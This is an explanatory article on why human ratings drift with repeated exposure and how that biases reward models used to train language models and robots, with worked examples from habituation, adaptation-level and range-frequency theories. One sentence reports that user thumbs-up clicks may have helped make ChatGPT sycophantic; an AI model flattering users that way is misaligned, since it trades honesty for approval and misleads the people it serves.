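# Why human ratings drift with repeated exposure, and what this does to agents trained on them

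## How agents learn from human ratings, and what rating drift is

Rating drift is a systematic change over time in the scores a person gives to things of the same quality. For example, a teacher may mark equally good essays more harshly on the third day than on the first, or a listener may find a joke less funny at the tenth hearing and score it lower. Researchers who study examinations have worked on the problem for decades, because a candidate's grade should not depend on the day the paper was marked. The problem now also affects machine learning, because many computer systems learn what to do from human scores, and the usual methods treat a change in the raters as a change in the behaviour they scored.

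An agent is a system that learns, such as a robot arm, a character in a video game, or a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT. It chooses what to do using a rule called its policy, and learning means changing that policy. In reinforcement learning, the changes depend on a number called the reward, and actions that led to more reward become more likely. A program can compute the reward for a game of Go from the rules, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a careful movement, so developers ask people to judge them. Here, a rater is anyone who supplies these judgements, whether a paid annotator, an ordinary user or someone who trains a robot while watching it.

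### Scores, comparisons and reward models

In scalar feedback, a rater scores one item on a scale, such as 0 to 10, while in pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two items. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the choice between scores and rankings the largest decision in collecting such data, and reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep scores as supplementary information.

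In practice the two formats overlap. Raters often record a comparison on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers reduce to a win or loss. Developers can also build pairs from scores by matching the highest-scored answer to a question with a lower-scored one, so a dataset of pairs may include answers that no rater compared directly.

Training an agent takes far more rewards than people can supply by hand, so developers use human ratings to train a reward model, usually a neural network, that predicts the score a person would give. For scalar feedback, the natural method is regression. Let x be a piece of behaviour, y the score that a rater gave it, and r(x) the model's prediction. Developers fit r by minimising the average of (r(x) − y)². If raters scored the same behaviour several times, the best prediction by this measure is the mean of their scores, regardless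 of order. For example, scores of 8, 7 and 6 give a reward of 7. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines regression with classification, in which the model estimates the probability that a rater would put a stretch of behaviour into each of several rating classes.

Comparisons contain no score to predict, so developers need a rule that links hidden rewards to visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

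P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P over those choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, adding ten points to both changes no probability, so the model's raw output has no absolute meaning.

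The two methods are mathematically related. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on individual scores limits the error in predicting comparisons. However, the proof measures both errors against true scores, which a drifting rater does not supply.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in language models as three stages. Developers fine-tune a model on example answers, fit a reward model to raters' comparisons, and then train the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to produce answers that score higher on the reward model, which now scores answers in place of the raters. A penalty in the last stage keeps the policy close to where it started. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the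 policy directly on the preferred and rejected answers, but they still depend on the same judgements.

Robot training tends to repeat the cycle of labelling and training many times. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), each round begins with a simulated robot arm making one attempt at a task, such as opening a drawer. The program stores the attempt, collects new labels on stored attempts, refits the reward model to all labels so far, recalculates the stored rewards and updates the policy. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, supplies the labels in place of people. With human raters, the same process would fit the reward model to judgements from the first hour and the last together.

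### Where human ratings enter training in 2026

The large developers still use human ratings, though they publish little about how. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes human-preference data among the material for the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how customers can also tune a model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses.

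Ordinary users are also raters. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that an April update to ChatGPT had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal, and that this may have been one of several changes that together made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, as well as data from vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention ratings.

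Lambert writes that it is unknown how much weight human judgements carry relative to judgements by AI models in the latest systems, and that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. When companies buy such data, according to Lambert, a typical smaller contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches while the two sides settle what they want. This matters for drift because the raters' instructions, their experience and the model they are judging can all change over that period.

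In robotics, the evidence comes more from research papers than from product documents. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) cites work in which robots learn from human preferences and work in which a teacher model provides the preferences. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated robot tasks in several classes, and the method used only the order of the classes, without assuming equal steps between them.

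### The assumption of a stationary reward

The formulas above have no term for time, so they assume a stationary reward, one that depends only on the behaviour and not on when, or how often, the rater has seen it. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's version, which uses comparisons, one answer to a given question has a fixed probability of beating another, and every label is a noisy sample of that probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, among other things, that preferences are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects, and adds that such assumptions often fail in practice.

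Few specialists would defend the assumption of a single fixed reward as a description of people. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert tells students that preferences "drift during and after labeling", while the guarantees of reinforcement learning theory assume that the reward stays fixed. Developers keep the assumption because it makes the problem tractable and because the harm is hard to see in a dataset built on it.

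*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), an early test of the harm from ignoring change in people, compared methods that infer what a person wants from how they demonstrate a task. Assuming that the demonstrator doesn't change made the inferences worse when the demonstrator was still learning. Modelling the demonstrator as a learner was enough for good performance in most cases, even with the wrong settings for how they learned. Behaviour that changed over time could even be more informative than steady behaviour, because it ruled out some explanations that a steady expert's choices left open. The same may not hold for raters, but the result is a reason not to treat all change as lost information.

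### The parts of a rating

A simple equation makes the problem easier to handle. For one rater and one item at time t,

score = q + s + d(t) + e

Here q is the true quality of the item, meaning the score it would get under one fixed standard. The term s is the rater's stable leaning, which is negative for a rater who always marks low. The term d(t) is the part of the rater's leaning that changes with time. Rating drift is the change in d(t), which starts at zero. The term e is random noise that averages to zero.

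Suppose three raters each score a recording of quality 7 on five occasions. The first gives 6.5, 8, 6, 7.5 and 7, and is inconsistent. The second gives 5 every time, and is severe. Severity is how far a rater's scores fall below other raters' scores for the same items. The third gives 8, 7.5, 7, 6.5 and 6, and is drifting. The first and third raters gave the same five scores in a different order, so a regression that ignores the order will learn a reward of 7 from either.

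Collecting more data reduces the effect of random noise but not of a shift shared by all raters. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.1. But if every rater becomes one point stricter, the mean is one point too low whether developers collect a hundred scores or a million. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument for raters whose state of mind shifts under stressful working conditions, and add that correlated shifts also reduce the number of effectively independent observations. They propose the shift as a hypothesis to test in language-model data and have not measured it.

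Stable severity is the easiest of the three to correct, and examination researchers have a standard tool for it. The many-facet Rasch model, in the form that Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, present, sets the log-odds of receiving one score category rather than the category below equal to

performance − task difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

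The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole period, so an analyst looking for drift has to allow a separate severity for each session or day. Simple agreement statistics are no substitute because, as Niu and colleagues point out, raters can agree closely while sharing a bias, and raters who all grow stricter at the same pace will still agree.

Inconsistency can also be mistaken for drift. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) studies agents that learn while a person watches and scores them. It plausibly suggests that ratings drift because raters at first reward an agent for trying but later expect it to reach the goal. The supporting plots show that, in longer tasks, a rater does not consistently give similar scores to similar behaviour. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would a rater who scores erratically throughout.

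### Four explanations for one falling score

Even a clear downward trend leaves open what has changed. Suppose a rater gives a robot arm 8 for opening a drawer on Monday and 7 on Friday. It helps to split the rating into what the rater experiences and what the rater then reports:

experience = q + h

score = a + c × experience + e

The term h is the effect of earlier exposure on the experience itself. The terms a and c describe how the rater turns an experience into a number, by shifting the scale and by stretching or squeezing it.

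The arm may have got worse, in which case q fell and the lower rating is accurate. Or the arm may have performed as before, but a smooth pull that impressed the rater on Monday was familiar by Friday, so h fell. The pull may also have looked just as good, but the rater has since seen better arms and now reserves an 8 for them, so a fell or c changed. Finally, the rater may have stopped paying attention. This can increase the noise, but it can also shrink c towards zero as the rater gives nearly everything a middling score. Ratings then fall for good items and rise for bad ones, and the overall average may hardly move.

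Replaying Monday's recording on Friday shows whether the arm or the rater has changed. A second score of 8 means the arm has changed, while a 7 means the rater has. Fresh items help narrow down the cause, since a fall confined to familiar behaviour points to exposure, and a loss of the distinction between good and bad attempts points to carelessness. Changes in the rater's experience and in their use of the scale are the hardest to tell apart, because the researcher sees only the number, and an equal fall for every item fits both a general loss of enthusiasm and a stricter use of numbers. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) sorts patterns in examiners' scores in a partly similar way, with separate categories for changing use of the middle and ends of the scale and for practice and fatigue.

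Standard datasets rarely allow any of these checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that these datasets often include timestamps, but that rater identities are unreliable and records of what each rater had seen before are usually missing.

The explanations also call for different remedies. If people tire of a phrase that an assistant keeps repeating, a low score for its tenth appearance is accurate, and a developer may want the assistant to learn from it. But the developer would be wrong to treat that score as a measure of how people rate the phrase when they first hear it. If raters have only become stricter in how they use the scale, the lower score doesn't reflect a change in the user's experience.

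### A flat record from an improving agent

In an example without noise, an agent's true quality rises from 6 to 7 over five rounds of training, while its raters become one point stricter at the same pace.

| Round | True quality | Change in raters | Recorded score | Score if raters saw the round 1 behaviour again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
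| 3 | 6.50 | −0.50 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 6.75 | −0.75 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 7.00 | −1.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

Anyone who looks only at the recorded scores will conclude that training has stalled. The scores would be the same if neither the agent nor the raters had changed, or if the agent had become a point worse and the raters a point more lenient. A reward model fitted to these scores assigns 6 to both the old and the new behaviour, and because of this bias, training does not favour the better one.

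Asking raters to compare the two behaviours directly in round 5 would recover the difference. The stricter standard lowers both scores by a point, so the gap is still 7 − 6 = 1, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a rater picks the new behaviour 73% of the time. Pairs built afterwards from the stored scores would compare 6 with 6 and show no difference. Direct comparison also works only if raters have become equally strict about both behaviours. If they have grown tired of the one they have seen most often, the change in their standards no longer cancels out, and the comparison drifts too.

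## Theories in which repetition changes the response

Psychologists have several theories of how repetition changes h, the effect of earlier exposure on a rater's experience. The theories disagree on whether h rises or falls, whether the change is limited to the repeated item or spreads to others, and whether a rest reverses it.

### Habituation and its signs

When a bell rings near a cat, the cat may turn its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use this example to introduce habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A stimulus is anything that provokes a response, such as a sound, a taste or a video clip. Habituation is specific to the repeated stimulus, and the response recovers after a break.

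Specificity means the cat will still turn towards a different sound. Recovery means it will turn towards the bell again after enough quiet. A less obvious sign of habituation is dishabituation, in which a novel stimulus brings the old response back without any rest. If a mouse runs past the cat and the bell then rings, the cat may turn towards the bell again.

Researchers differ on how many of these signs to require. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, require only the decline and the recovery, a definition loose enough to cover single cells and electronic circuits. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, also look for a fresh response to a changed stimulus and for dishabituation. The stricter definition is more useful for human raters because it helps distinguish habituation from general tiredness.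 A tired rater will also respond weakly and recover after a break, but tiredness would not make a rater respond weakly to one clip and strongly to the next.

Davis and Egger list nine features of habituation that Thompson and Spencer published in 1966, several of which are relevant to rating work. The response falls faster when the stimulus comes more often. It falls less for strong stimuli, and sometimes not at all. The decline tends to be faster after each break, and repetitions after the response has levelled off can still delay its recovery. Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli. A learning agent's behaviour may change only slightly from one update to the next, so a rater who has watched the old version of a movement fifty times may already respond weakly to the new one.

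*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation is sometimes specific to the place where it developed. If this holds for raters, showing them an old clip in a new room or on a new screen could restore some of their initial response, even without a break.

Most of this evidence concerns reflexes and shifts of attention, and a cat that ignores a bell doesn't necessarily like or dislike the bell any less than before. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* comes closer to measuring value, because it applies the classic features of habituation to reinforcers, which are events, such as a delivery of food, that make an animal repeat whatever it did to get them. It predicts that an animal will work less hard for food as a session goes on, then harder again at the start of the next session. The decline within a session should also be steeper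 by the fifth daily session than on the first day. A rater who followed the same pattern would start each day with renewed enthusiasm but lose it sooner than the day before.

If a rating reflects the strength of a feeling, habituation should move it towards neutral. The score for a charming phrase should fall as the charm fades, while a grating voice should score higher as listeners get used to it.

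### A model of decline and recovery

Smart and colleagues build a minimal mathematical model of habituation from a fading memory and a response that weakens as the memory grows:

dx/dt = βu − αx

y = u / (1 + x^N)

Here u is the strength of the stimulus at a given moment, x is the memory of recent stimulation, and y is the response. The constant β sets how fast the stimulus builds up the memory, α sets how fast the memory fades, and N, which is at least 1, sets how sharply the memory suppresses the response.

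Suppose a rater watches the same short clip every ten minutes. Let N be 1, let each showing add 1 to the memory, and let the memory halve every ten minutes. Just before the second showing, the memory is 0.5, so the response is 1/1.5, or 67% of the response to the first. The second showing raises the memory to 1.5, and it fades to 0.75 by the third.

| Showing | Memory just before it | Response, as % of the first |
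|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 57 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 52 |
| 6, after an hour's rest | 0.03 | 97 |

Without the rest, the response would settle at 50%, where each showing adds as much memory as the rater loses before the next. With twenty minutes between showings, it would settle at 75%. Smart and colleagues also show how to include dishabituation by adding a term that lets a novel stimulus reduce the memory. If an interruption halved the memory just before a sixth showing without the rest, the response would be 67% instead of 51%.

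Because the memory divides the response, strong responses fall by more than weak ones. If two clips at first produce responses of 8 and 4, and the rater habituates equally to both, the responses fall towards 4 and 2, and the gap shrinks from four points towards two. The scores would look much like those of a rater who had started using a narrower range of the scale. A fixed correction, such as adding a point for every earlier showing, would therefore repair some scores and distort others.

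People may also habituate at different speeds. Fruit flies jump when the light suddenly goes off, and Smart and colleagues describe how a team fitted a version of the model to 1,050 of these responses from each of more than a hundred flies. The flies differed substantially, and the differences were stable over weeks. If raters vary in the same way, a correction based on one average curve will be too large for some of them and too small for others.

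The minimal model wrongly predicts that a stronger stimulus causes a steeper proportional decline, because it builds more memory. Thompson and Spencer listed the opposite. Smart and colleagues repair this with an extra step that limits how much strong stimuli add to the memory. The effect of spacing is harder to fit. Davis and Egger describe experiments in which startle responses declined faster during a series of closely spaced sounds than during a series of widely spaced ones. But when the experimenters later tested all the animals at the same spacing, those that had heard the widely spaced sounds showed the greater decrease. A model with a single fading memory predicts the reverse. Spacing out repeated items may therefore reduce the decline in ratings that a developer sees during a session but leave a larger decline afterward.

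### Sensory adaptation

A person who walks into a freshly painted room notices the smell at once but barely notices it a few minutes later. This is partly because of sensory adaptation, in which a sense organ or sensory pathway responds less under continued stimulation. A person rating the smell at that point would be judging a weaker sensation, even though their opinion of paint had not changed.

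Davis and Egger explain that researchers told the two processes apart in animals by recording from the first relay of the auditory system in the brain. The electrical activity there was the same after the animal had stopped responding as before. The signal was still arriving, so the change had to be further along the pathway.

Such recordings are hard to get from a paid annotator, and switching to a different stimulus doesn't always settle the question. Eyes that have adapted to red light still respond well to green, so a strong response to green fits either explanation. Dishabituation is better evidence. In an example from Texas Wesleyan University's *Unlearned Adaptive Behaviors*, a person stops being startled by someone's repeated sneezes, but after a door slams loudly, the next sneeze startles them again. If their ears or muscles had worn out, the slam would not have restored the response.

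The vocabulary varies between fields. Smart and colleagues use "adaptation" in an engineering sense, to mean that a system's output returns to a set level under a constant input. *Habituation to pain* notes that some researchers distinguish central habituation, in the spinal cord and brain, from changes nearer the point of stimulation.

Sensory adaptation is a plausible cause of drift when people rate smells, tastes, loudness or brightness. It should matter much less when they rate a language model's answers, because the text stays just as legible after a hundred answers.

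### Sensitisation and the dual-process theory

Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitisation. A dripping tap, for example, may be barely noticeable at first and unbearable an hour later. In *Habituation*, Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed a dual-process theory in which a repeated stimulus sets off both habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitisation, which strengthens it. The two processes develop independently, and the observed behaviour is their combined result. Their experiments used a leg reflex in cats, which the spinal cord controls without the brain, and the startle response of rats to sound.

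Poon and Young (2006), in *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, explain that the theory places habituation in the pathway from the particular stimulus to the response, and sensitisation in a "state system" that sets the animal's general level of arousal. This is why sensitisation can spread to other stimuli. A rater annoyed by one answer may be harsher on the next, even if the two have nothing in common.

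Sensitisation and habituation also differ in timing. According to *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, sensitisation, when it occurs, dominates at the start of a session and habituation dominates later, so the response rises before it falls. In the example of the repeated clip, if arousal added 45 percentage points to the second response and 10 to the fourth, the response would rise from 100% to 112% and then fall to 63%. EBSCO's *Habituation and sensitization* describes sensitisation as generally short-lived, whereas recovery from habituation can take several days. Davis and Egger therefore suggest that a later session gives a cleaner measure of habituation, because less sensitisation remains to hide it.

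If repetition sensitises raters, their ratings should move away from neutral, with higher scores for what they enjoy and lower scores for what irritates them. The effect should be most visible with intense material, so a rater who checks violent or abusive text is more likely to show it than one who grades summaries of business news.

Specialists still dispute parts of the theory. Poon and Young argue that sensitisation can also arise in the same pathway as habituation. They point to a frog reflex in which both occur at a single junction between nerve cells. In such cases sensitisation need not spread to everything else.

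Theories also disagree about dishabituation. Groves and Thompson's theory treats it as a burst of sensitisation on top of habituation that remains in place. In a rival theory from the Russian psychologist Evgeny Sokolov, the brain compares each stimulus with a stored model of what it expects, and a novel event disrupts the habituation itself. The difference matters to anyone who inserts a new item to restore a rater's response. If the item works by raising arousal, it may strengthen the response to everything that follows, including items the rater has never seen.

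Steiner and Barry tested this with 24 students, who heard ten identical tones about 14 seconds apart, then a different tone, then the original again. They measured brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance, which show that a person has noticed something. These responses shrank over the ten tones and grew for the different tone. When the original returned, they were still larger than before the different tone, an effect called dishabituation. General arousal also rose, but the students whose arousal rose most did not reliably show the most dishabituation. The correlation between the two was 0.21 when the students had no task and 0.17 when they had to count the tones.

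Steiner and Barry conclude that dishabituation is a disruption of habituation, not a form of sensitisation. Their result favours this conclusion but doesn't settle it, since an experiment with 24 people would miss a true correlation of 0.4 more than a third of the time. Counting made the responses larger, but they still declined, which is more directly relevant to raters because they always have a task.

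### Mere exposure

Liking doesn't have to rise and fall with the strength of a response. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure alone is enough to improve a person's attitude towards a thing. He used "mere" to mean only that the person can perceive the thing, without any reward or interaction. The paper opens with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a large black bag. The professor said that the other students went from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship.

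Zajonc also compared how much people like words with how often they meet them. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "possible" and "impossible", and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. The word that most students preferred was also the more common one in print in 126 of the 154 pairs, and in 71 of the 77 pairs on which students agreed most. This is weak evidence for an effect of exposure, because people may write about happiness more than unhappiness because they prefer it. Zajonc discussed this question of cause and effect. Stronger support comes from experiments that control how often people see unfamiliar words and symbols.

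Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why people come to like things more with repeated exposure. One is that a familiar thing is easier to take in, and this ease feels pleasant. The other is that people are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad happens. This second process is a kind of habituation, in which a mildly negative response weakens and liking goes up. A rater may find the first abrupt swing of a robot arm unsettling and give it a low score, then score the same swing higher once it has proved harmless.

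Zajonc expected the gains to shrink with each exposure, and Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* says the first few exposures matter most. The improvement should be specific to the item the rater has seen, and it should last through a rest as long as the item remains familiar. The effect isn't universal. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a team that failed to find it for faces. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a face alone, in which case the feeling might have changed even though the ratings didn't.

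### Liking that rises and then falls

Zajonc knew that his hypothesis seemed to contradict the saying that familiarity breeds contempt. He also observed that advertisers, who depend on exposure, warn against too much of it. In a two-factor account associated with the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, each exposure raises liking by making the thing more familiar, but also lowers it by making the thing more tedious. Familiarity builds quickly and levels off while tedium keeps growing, so liking can rise at first and then fall.

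An invented formula shows the shape. Let n be the number of times a rater has already seen a clip, and let

liking = 5 + 3(1 − 0.5^n) − 0.2n

The middle term is the benefit of familiarity, which cannot exceed 3 points, and the last term is tedium. Liking starts at 5.0, rises to 7.0 after three showings, returns to 5.0 after fifteen, and falls to 4.0 after twenty. A researcher who stopped at the fourth score would report that repetition makes raters more generous, and one who compared only the first and sixteenth scores would find no drift.

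A rest should raise liking if tedium fades faster than familiarity. Suppose a rater takes a week off after fifteen showings and loses half of the tedium but none of the familiarity. Liking then rises from 5.0 to 6.5, which is higher than when the clip was new. Simple recovery from habituation would only return the response to its starting level.

The dual-process theory also predicts a rise followed by a fall, but in the strength of the response rather than in liking, so unpleasant items can distinguish it from the two-factor account. If sensitisation comes first, the dual-process theory predicts that a rater's dislike should deepen and then fade. The two-factor account predicts that dislike should ease and then return as tedium builds. The weakness of the two-factor account is that it can fit almost any single curve unless the researcher predicts in advance where the peak will fall.

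The table shows the drift expected from each process acting alone. Movement towards neutral means that good items lose points and bad items gain them.

| Process | Expected drift in scores | Items affected | Effect of a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Towards neutral | The repeated item and, less strongly, similar ones | Reverses most of it, though some can last for days or weeks |
| Sensitisation | Away from neutral | Often other items as well | Reverses it, usually sooner than habituation |
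| Sensory adaptation | Towards neutral, as the sensation weakens | Anything that relies on the same sensory pathway | Reverses it, often within minutes |
| Mere exposure | Up, by less each time | The repeated item | Little, while the item stays familiar |
| Familiarity with tedium | Up, then down | The repeated item | Reduces the tedium, and may leave the score above its starting point |

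## Theories in which repetition changes the standard of judgement

A score can also drift when the experience behind it stays the same, if there is a change in a or c, the terms that turn an experience into a number. Several theories attribute this change to the rater's standard of judgement, the level or range of quality the rater compares an item with. The standard depends partly on what the rater has seen before, such as the other attempts that morning. Two further accounts, ease and fatigue, concern how the work of judging changes with practice and over a long session.

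### Adaptation level

Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson put forward in 1947, treats the standard as a single number. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, describe this adaptation level as a weighted average of everything relevant that a person has met, including the items in the current session, the background, and memories from before the session. An item at the adaptation level seems average, and people judge other items by their distance from it:

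judgement = s − AL

Here, s is the value of the item to the person and AL is the adaptation level. In one study that Birnbaum and Rouvere cite, researchers asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten answered 36 on average, college students 41, and people in their seventies about 49.

Helson's average has no clock in it, so a dinner last week counts no more than one last year. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give a widely used version that favours recent events:

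new AL = old AL + α × (last item − old AL)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the standard moves. Their example uses an α of 0.5 and follows something pleasant, such as hours of sunshine, over a week.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of sunshine | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
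| Difference | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Tuesday and Friday both have five hours of sunshine, but Tuesday seems good and Friday seems poor because a much sunnier Wednesday raised the standard in between. By the same logic, after one brilliant answer from a language model, raters should score the next few ordinary answers lower, until enough ordinary answers have brought the standard back down.

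A single α is probably too simple. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an experiment on lifted weights in which extreme weights affected people's judgements less than Helson's theory predicts. They also cite the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in 1917 and seem to have compared their later lives with their former wealth for decades. A rater could therefore largely disregard one exceptionally good answer or compare every later answer with it, and the theory doesn't specify which.

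### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in the 1960s as an alternative. It replaces Helson's single number with the whole set of items a person has in mind, and makes each judgement a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank:

judgement = w × F + (1 − w) × R

R = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

F = (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

R is the range value, F is the rank value (Parducci's "frequency"), and n is the number of items, ranked from 1 for the worst. The weight w sets how much rank counts, and Birnbaum and Rouvere put its typical value at about 0.5. All three results lie between 0 and 1, so a judgement on a scale from 0 to 10 is ten times the calculated value.

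Suppose an agent's first five attempts have true performances of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The attempt at 60 is halfway along the range, so R is 40/80, or 0.5. It is third of five, so F is 2/4, also 0.5. With equal weights, the judgement is 0.5. After more training, the agent's attempts have true performances of 50, 60, 80, 90 and 100. For the attempt at 60, R is now 10/50, or 0.2, and F is 1/4, or 0.25, so the judgement is 0.225. On the 0 to 10 scale, a rater would give 5 to the first attempt at 60 and 2.25 to the second, although the two were equally good.

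How far the rating falls depends on how much the rater remembers. If the rater remembers all ten attempts, the range is still 20 to 100, and an attempt at 60 gets about 0.44. Most of the drift in the example therefore comes from the rater forgetting the agent's poor early attempts.

Adaptation-level theory also predicts a fall here, because the average rises from 60 to 76. To separate the theories, Birnbaum and Rouvere changed an item's rank while barely changing the average. They asked volunteers to imagine learning what 22 equally good colleagues earned, and to rate from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. Each volunteer saw one of two lists, both running from $40,000 to $52,000, but $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in the first and fourteenth in the second. The second list's average was about $700 higher, so adaptation-level theory predicts a slightly lower rating for $46,000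 there. Volunteers rated it higher, as its rank predicts.

The main analysis excluded 104 of the 325 volunteers for unusual answers. Of those, 64 had seen the first list, so the groups were no longer strictly random. Still, the ratings for the two lists also crossed near $44,000 and $48,000, as range-frequency theory predicted, and uneven exclusions are unlikely to explain that. Rank alone doesn't explain the ratings either, because moving the top or bottom of a list also changed them. Hayes and Wedell (2023) describe similar competing explanations, based on average, range and rank, in models of how people learn from rewards.

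Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) also applied the theory to ratings of students' exam performance, which is closer to what a rater of agents does. But the volunteers in the salary study read the whole list before rating any salary. A rater who sees attempts one at a time has to remember the range, which keeps changing.

Raters also have a standard before they start rating. Birnbaum and Rouvere fitted the theory to the answers of 191 full-time workers, grouped by income. Those who earned under $40,000 answered as if the relevant salaries ran from about $27,000 to $58,000. For those who earned at least $85,000, the estimated range was about $39,000 to $69,000. The estimates depend on an assumed shape for the distribution, but they suggest how a newcomer and someone who has used strong models for a year could disagree from the first item.

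Some training methods change the rating scale on purpose as the agent learns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* does this to match how people might give feedback. It starts with narrow rating classes that distinguish between poor attempts. As the agent improves, it merges these into one low class, and it adds a new class when an attempt falls outside the current range. A rater whose range had moved up in the same way would give nearly all the early attempts the lowest score.

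### A new label or a new experience

When people call a weight "very heavy" among light ones and "very light" among heavy ones, the weight may feel the same both times. The psychologist S. S. Stevens raised this objection to Helson's evidence in 1958. Frederick and Loewenstein call the problem scale norming, and it applies to any scale whose ends people must define for themselves.

To tell a shifted standard from desensitisation, they suggest testing how well people still distinguish one item from another. A standard that moves to the current level preserves or sharpens sensitivity to differences, while desensitisation, a general weakening of the response, dulls it. A new prisoner, for example, may be so miserable in a seven-foot cell that a nine-foot cell seems hardly better, but once he is used to the small cell, the larger one looks like a real improvement. In the agent example above,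 the gap between the ratings of attempts at 60 and 80 grows from 0.25 to 0.325 as the agent improves, whereas habituation in its simplest form would shrink it. The test can fail if the agent becomes erratic, because a wider range of attempts also shrinks gaps under Parducci's formula.

A rater who has become better at noticing differences may feel differently or only score differently, and measures other than ratings can help show which. Frederick and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which people who had already faced a threat rated a later situation as less threatening. Their skin conductance was lower too, so the change went beyond how they described the threat. In another study, veterans held a finger in hot water. Those with severe past injuries took 10.1 seconds to call it painful and kept the finger in for 58 seconds, compared with 4.7 and 27 seconds for those with milder injuries.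 But Frederick and Loewenstein point out that the severely injured men may have felt the same pain and had a different standard for how much to tolerate.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once thought that people's standards change while their experience does not. In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* (Kahneman, 2008), he recalls suspecting that Californians were happier than other Americans but no more satisfied, because they had come to expect more from life. If so, good circumstances should affect people's moment-to-moment feelings more than their overall satisfaction. His team asked large samples of women to reconstruct a day in detail and report how they felt in each episode. Income, marriage and education affected these feelings less than they affected satisfaction, and Kahneman gave up the idea. His results concern whole lives, and a standard for robot arms may behave differently.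 Still, the results show that a plausible explanation based on rising standards can prove wrong when researchers measure experience separately.

Both kinds of change may happen together. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* finds that making one colour category more common shifts where people draw the line between colours, as range-frequency theory predicts. It also changes how similar the colours seem in a task that involves no categories.

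Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks might drift less than scores. Frederick and Loewenstein cite evidence that context changes how good or bad something seems without turning bad into good. For example, people don't rate losing fifty dollars at cards as a good result, even when they usually lose more. However, raters still have to decide where good begins, and Frederick and Loewenstein doubt that this line is immune to recent experience.

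### Expectation as a learned prediction

Psychologists use the same kind of update to describe how people learn what to expect. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, a person predicts an outcome, observes it, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

Suppose a rater expects 5, the agent delivers 8 every time, and the learning rate is 0.3. The first attempt exceeds expectation by 3. The rater then expects 5 + 0.3 × 3, or 5.9, so the second attempt exceeds expectation by 2.1 and the third by 1.47, with the gap shrinking by 30% each time.

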